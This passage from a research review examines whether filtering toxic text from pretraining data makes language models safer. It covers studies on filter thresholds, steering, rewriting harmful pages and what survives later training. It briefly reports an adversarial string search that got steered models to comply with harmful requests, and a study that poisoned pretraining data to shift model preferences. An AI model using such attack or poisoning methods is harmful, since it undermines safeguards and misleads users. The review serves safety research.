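| Above 0.5 | 76% | 30.0% | 65.2% | −1.8% | −2.0% |
| Above 0.3 | 61% | 19.8% | 55.0% | −5.2% | −2.7% |
| Below 0.06 | 92% | 49.6% | 87.8% | +1.4% | +1.7% |

The strictest filter cut the share of non-toxic prompts with a toxic continuation by more than half, from 41.8% to 19.8%. A threshold of 0.5 achieved about half of that reduction and lowered the score on each of the other two tests by roughly 2%. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 nearly tripled the loss in recognition. Most of that loss came from DynaHate, a collection of adversarial examples of hate speech. On its hardest round, the score (an AUC multiplied by 100) fell from 84.2 to 75.6, while on Toxigen, a set of subtler statements about minorities, it fell only from 91.1 to 90.2.

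The steep drop at 0.3 comes from a single training run, and the same threshold on the Pile lowered recognition by only 2.7%. Some of the smaller differences may be noise. Longpre and colleagues list the model trained on all of C4 in two sets of results, with scores of 91.2 and 93.1 on the same recognition test. Its average over all four tests differs by only about 0.1 points.

The last row of the table shows the opposite filter, which removed the *least* toxic 8% of the data. The resulting model recognised toxicity best on all four tests and answered questions better than the unfiltered model, but it was also the most toxic. Someone building a moderation tool might reasonably accept that trade-off, and Longpre and colleagues recommend it for such uses. They also suggest that developers in general should prioritise recognising toxicity during pretraining, because later methods can reduce the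 toxicity of what the model writes.

Having less data may explain some of the drop in question answering, but their other experiments suggest that the kind of text matters more than the amount. Removing code and mathematics, 19% of the Pile, changed average question-answering performance by 0.1%. Removing books (7%) lowered it by 2.7%, and removing general web pages (27%) lowered it by 4.8%. Books and web pages also contain the most toxic text, so much of what a toxicity filter removes comes from the sources that help most with question answering. These comparisons don't replace a control that removes text at random, but they make it unlikely that the amount of data alone explains the drop.

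Quality filters, by contrast, slightly increased toxicity. Longpre and colleagues used a classifier that favours text resembling Wikipedia and books, and tried four thresholds on C4. All four improved question answering on average, even the one that removed more than half of the data, but they also raised the share of non-toxic prompts with a toxic continuation from 41.8% to between 44.0% and 46.0%. Removing the highest-quality text instead also raised the share, to 44.3%, so well-written text cannot simply be more toxic than the rest.

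### Whether a model has to know toxicity to avoid it

If seeing more abuse helps a model recognise it, the model might also be easier to train or steer away from producing it. Kenneth Li and three colleagues at Harvard tested this in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They trained models of the Olmo-1B design, which has about a billion parameters, on a fixed 20 billion tokens of C4 plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an online forum known for extreme content. The 4chan share ranged from 0% to 25% of the data in steps of 5%, and they trained two models for each mixture.

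Their explanation starts from the fact that a model represents far more concepts than its internal activations have dimensions. If each concept corresponds to a direction, some directions must overlap. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of concept *i* as its largest overlap with any other concept:

$$E_i = \max_{j \neq i} \left| v_i \cdot v_j \right|$$

Here *v_i* is the direction for concept *i*, scaled to length 1. If the direction for toxicity overlaps with the one for sport, pushing the model away from toxicity would also disturb what it writes about sport. In a toy model with 12 features and 4 dimensions, a rare feature became less entangled as its share of the training data grew.

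For the Olmo models, the researchers used a less direct test. They trained a simple linear classifier on the activations of each attention head to tell toxic texts from harmless ones. Each model has 384 of these heads, which relate tokens to one another. Average accuracy was about one percentage point higher in the model trained with 25% 4chan posts than in the one trained with none. The gain was small, but the model trained with 4chan posts also had more heads with especially high accuracy, and those heads matter for steering.

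Steering means shifting a model's activations along a chosen direction while it writes. Li and colleagues steered 30 heads away from toxicity at three strengths. They also tried instructing the model to be respectful, instruction tuning (further training on example requests and answers), and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. The table compares the model trained only on C4 with the one whose training data was 10% 4chan posts. Toxicity is scored from 0 to 100, and loss is measured on ordinary web text.

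| Treatment | RealToxicityPrompts: C4 only | With 4chan | Toxigen: C4 only | With 4chan | Loss: C4 only | With 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 31.2 | 46.1 | 41.4 | 49.5 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 31.0 | 24.8 | 32.1 | 29.1 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 24.8 | 20.1 | 36.3 | 16.3 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 20.4 | 14.3 | 28.3 | 8.2 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
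| Strong steering | 13.3 | 7.1 | 19.8 | 2.6 | 2.88 | 3.23 |
| Instruction tuning | 28.0 | 25.8 | 39.3 | 37.6 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| DPO | 29.7 | 13.0 | 38.9 | 27.5 | 2.71 | 2.73 |

The base model trained with 4chan posts was clearly more toxic than the one trained without them, but after every treatment it was the less toxic of the two. Steering at a given strength raised its loss more, so it is fairer to compare the models at similar loss, where its advantage is smaller. The 4chan model with medium steering and the other model with strong steering had almost the same loss, 2.85 and 2.88. The 4chan model was then much less toxic on Toxigen (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts (14.3 against 13.3). With weak steering, the losses were also similar, and the 4chan model was less toxic on both.

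The most striking result came from DPO, which barely reduced toxicity in the model trained only on C4 but reduced it by more than two-thirds on RealToxicityPrompts in the 4chan model. Instruction tuning gave a difference of only about two points. Li and colleagues also tested resistance to attack, with less convincing results. They searched for strings of characters that would make the strongly steered models comply with 200 harmful requests. The search succeeded 38.5% of the time for the 4chan model and 46% for the C4-only model, a gap that could be chance.

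The experiment added 4chan posts to C4, which its makers had already filtered with a word list. This differs from leaving the web's own toxic pages in place. Toxic documents made up 4.3% of GPT-2's corpus, and the mixture with 5% 4chan posts is closest to that share. Its toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts after DPO was 19.9, between the two models in the table. The models with 4chan posts also trained on more text, and no control received the same amount of extra C4. More data could therefore explain part of the benefit, though it would not obviously make toxicity easier to remove. Beyond 10% 4chan posts, toxicity after steering rose again.

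### Rewriting harmful text instead of deleting it

A developer can teach a model about abuse without having it imitate the original pages. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) did this with a 1.7-billion-parameter model in *Safety Pretraining*. They scored web pages from 0 to 5 for harm, including dangerous instructions and fraud as well as abuse, then had a language model rewrite harmful pages with an explanation of the context. In one example, a caption for a postcard of a lynching in Minnesota became a conversation in which a parent explains to a child what happened and why it was wrong.

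Maini and colleagues turned the most harmful pages into short moral lessons and into conversations in which an assistant refuses a request. They also scattered a special token through harmful text as a warning. When the model writes, a search procedure can drop any continuation that seems likely to lead to that token. All these measures together cut the share of harmful requests that succeeded from 38.8% to 8.4%, so the drop can't be credited to cleaner pretraining text alone. The model showed no loss on standard language tests, though it refused harmless requests somewhat more often.

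A follow-up study, *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), separates the effect of deletion from that of the other interventions more clearly. It compares models of the same size trained on 600 billion tokens. One was trained only on safe text, while the others received the rewritten pages and refusals from the start, after 20% of training, or after 60%. With ordinary sampling, the base model trained only on safe text was the most likely to continue a harmful request. The base models that received the new material after 20% or 60% of training were the safest.

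All the alternatives in that comparison had learned from refusals or rewritten text, and none from unfiltered pages alone. The result is good evidence that deletion alone is worse than deletion followed by teaching, but it doesn't show whether deletion is worse than doing nothing. The benchmarks also suggest that deletion loses facts. The model trained only on safe text answered 6.0% of questions correctly on a trivia test, compared with 12.7% for the model trained with the rewritten pages from the start. Their average scores over seven benchmarks were much closer, at 36.1% and 37.2%.

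*Detoxification for LLM* reports that training on rewritten text also substantially reduced toxicity and barely affected performance on other tasks, though the quality of the generated text fell slightly.

### Facts and tendencies

Filtering has worked much better against dangerous knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens and tried to prevent them from learning biology that could help someone make a weapon. Their strongest filter used a list of technical terms to remove about 8% of the pretraining documents. A less strict version, for a later stage of training, passed documents containing those terms to a classifier and kept the ones it labeled harmless.

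The filtered models did poorly on questions about the removed material but showed no loss of unrelated abilities. When trained on up to 300 million tokens of text about the removed subject, over 10,000 steps, they resisted relearning it more than ten times as long as models protected only by later training. The filtered models could still use such information when it appeared in the prompt.

O'Brien and colleagues then ran similar attacks on the models from *Safety Pretraining*. Filtered versions did not consistently resist further training better than unfiltered ones, and a few examples of bad behaviour in the prompt were enough to make them copy it. The researchers hypothesize that the difference lies in what the filter is trying to prevent. A fact about a virus is precise and appears in few documents, so a model that never sees those documents can't easily work it out. Toxicity and willingness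 to help with harmful requests are tendencies that require no special information.

This distinction makes sense of several results. To write an insult, a model needs common words and a rough idea of how people quarrel, and it can learn both from novels and news reports that no reasonable filter would remove. A toxic prompt supplies whatever is missing. That would explain why toxic prompts still drew toxic text so often from the most strictly filtered C4 model. But the evidence for the distinction comes from different models, filters and tests. A direct comparison would apply both kinds of filter to the same corpus and then run the same attacks on the resulting models.

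In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Neil Rathi and Alec Radford tested whether filtering makes a model harder to control. They removed medical text, as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, from the pretraining data of models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, either by deleting whole documents or by hiding individual medical tokens. For the largest model, hiding tokens set medical learning back as much as cutting the training computation by a factor of 7,000, compared with a factor of about 30 for deleting documents.

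These models could still tell medical text from other text. A linear classifier on their activations did only slightly worse than one on an unfiltered model's, and the gap closed as the models grew. Rathi and Radford also trained the largest models to refuse medical questions and answer other questions. The model trained with hidden tokens refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model and still answered the others. The model trained with deleted documents refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

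Rathi and Radford think this is consistent with the argument that a model must know what it is supposed to avoid. A model trained without medical text can refuse medical questions because the words are unfamiliar, but this doesn't work for toxicity, whose words also appear in harmless text. In a further test that supports this explanation, the filtered models had trouble telling text about neurology from text about infectious disease, since both were unfamiliar. Telling an insult from a quotation of one is probably more like this task than like refusing medical questions. Toxicity filters also usually delete whole documents, the method that made refusals harder to teach.

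### What remains after later training

Most people use models that have had instruction tuning and much other training after pretraining. A filter is worth its cost for such a model only if some of the benefit remains. One way to express this is the share of the original difference that survives:

$$R = \frac{t'_u - t'_f}{t_u - t_f}$$

Here *t_u* and *t_f* are the toxicity of the unfiltered and filtered base models, and the primed symbols are the toxicity of the same models after later training. *R* is 1 if the whole benefit survives, 0 if none does, and negative if the filtered model ends up more toxic than the unfiltered one.

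With the C4-only model treated as the filtered one, the difference on RealToxicityPrompts in the Olmo experiment was 14.9 points before later training, −2.2 after instruction tuning (an *R* of about −15%) and −16.7 after DPO (an *R* of about −110%). These figures should not be taken as typical of a finished assistant. The two kinds of training lowered the C4-only model's toxicity only slightly, from 31.2 to 28.0 in one case and 29.7 in the other, whereas developers of commercial assistants train specifically against abuse and for much longer. If such training brings both models' toxicity close to zero, the difference between them will also be small.

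Other work finds that instruction tuning shrinks differences from pretraining but doesn't reverse them. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) measures how often models prefer one of two rival entities after text favouring it is planted in their pretraining data. In a model with 65 million parameters, planted text making up 0.1% of the tokens raised that preference by 18.6 percentage points before instruction tuning and 7.4 afterwards, so about 40% of the effect survived. In models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters, less than 15% survived the same instruction tuning. If toxicity behaves the same way, tests on small models overstate how much of a filter's benefit reaches users. But a preference between two names is narrow, and a tendency to write abuse may be harder or easier to train away.

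*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) filtered discussion of AI out of the pretraining data to test whether such text makes models behave badly. Here too, the gap between filtered and unfiltered models largely disappeared after later training. All the models compared had also learned from extra documents describing well-behaved AI, which may have left little for the filter to improve.

Some effects of pretraining data last, however. Longpre and colleagues trained each model specifically for toxicity recognition and question answering before testing it on those tasks, and models pretrained on filtered text still did worse. The loss of ability may therefore outlast the reduction in toxicity. A developer who expects later training to remove most toxicity anyway would then lose some ability for little benefit, at least with a strict filter.

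How much filtering harms a model's performance may also depend on scale. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) compared a 670-million-token sample of raw web text with five filtered versions of it, using models of up to a billion parameters. The smallest models learned better from most of the filtered versions. Models with 330 million parameters or more learned better from the raw text once they had trained long enough, with many passes over the same data. The rubbish apparently didn't stop large models from learning something from the rest.

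Those filters were meant to improve quality, and they removed between half and 98% of the text. Mohri and colleagues judged the models by their loss on ordinary and educational text. They did not measure toxicity, so their result is no reason to think that a large model trained on raw web text would avoid toxic language. It does suggest that discarding text hurts a model's performance more when the developer has more computing power than data. In that situation, a toxicity filter would do little harm if it removed 2% of a corpus but could do a great deal if it removed 78%.

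The toxicity experiments described here used models with between 1 and 1.7 billion parameters, a small fraction of the size of current assistants, and their later training was brief. A mild filter still seems reasonable for a base model that people will use directly, because it reduces toxicity immediately and its drawbacks are small. For an assistant, the case for filtering depends on the value of *R*, which nobody has measured at a realistic scale.

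Measuring whether the benefit of filtering lasts would require giving a filtered and an unfiltered model the same later training and testing both for toxicity before and after. The second test would have to use ordinary user requests instead of an empty prompt, and it would need a large sample. If the two models' toxicity rates after later training were 0.10% and 0.02%, detecting the difference with 80% power would take about 15,000 responses from each model, one per request.

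A third test should follow further training on harmless data. Users often train open models on their own data, which can weaken safety training even when the data is harmless. Sam and colleagues trained their finished models on school mathematics problems and then repeated the safety tests. With ordinary sampling, the models that had received refusals and rewritten text from the start, or after 20% of pretraining, held up best. A toxicity filter could matter most at this stage, if the further training weakens the safety training and the model reverts to what it learned first.
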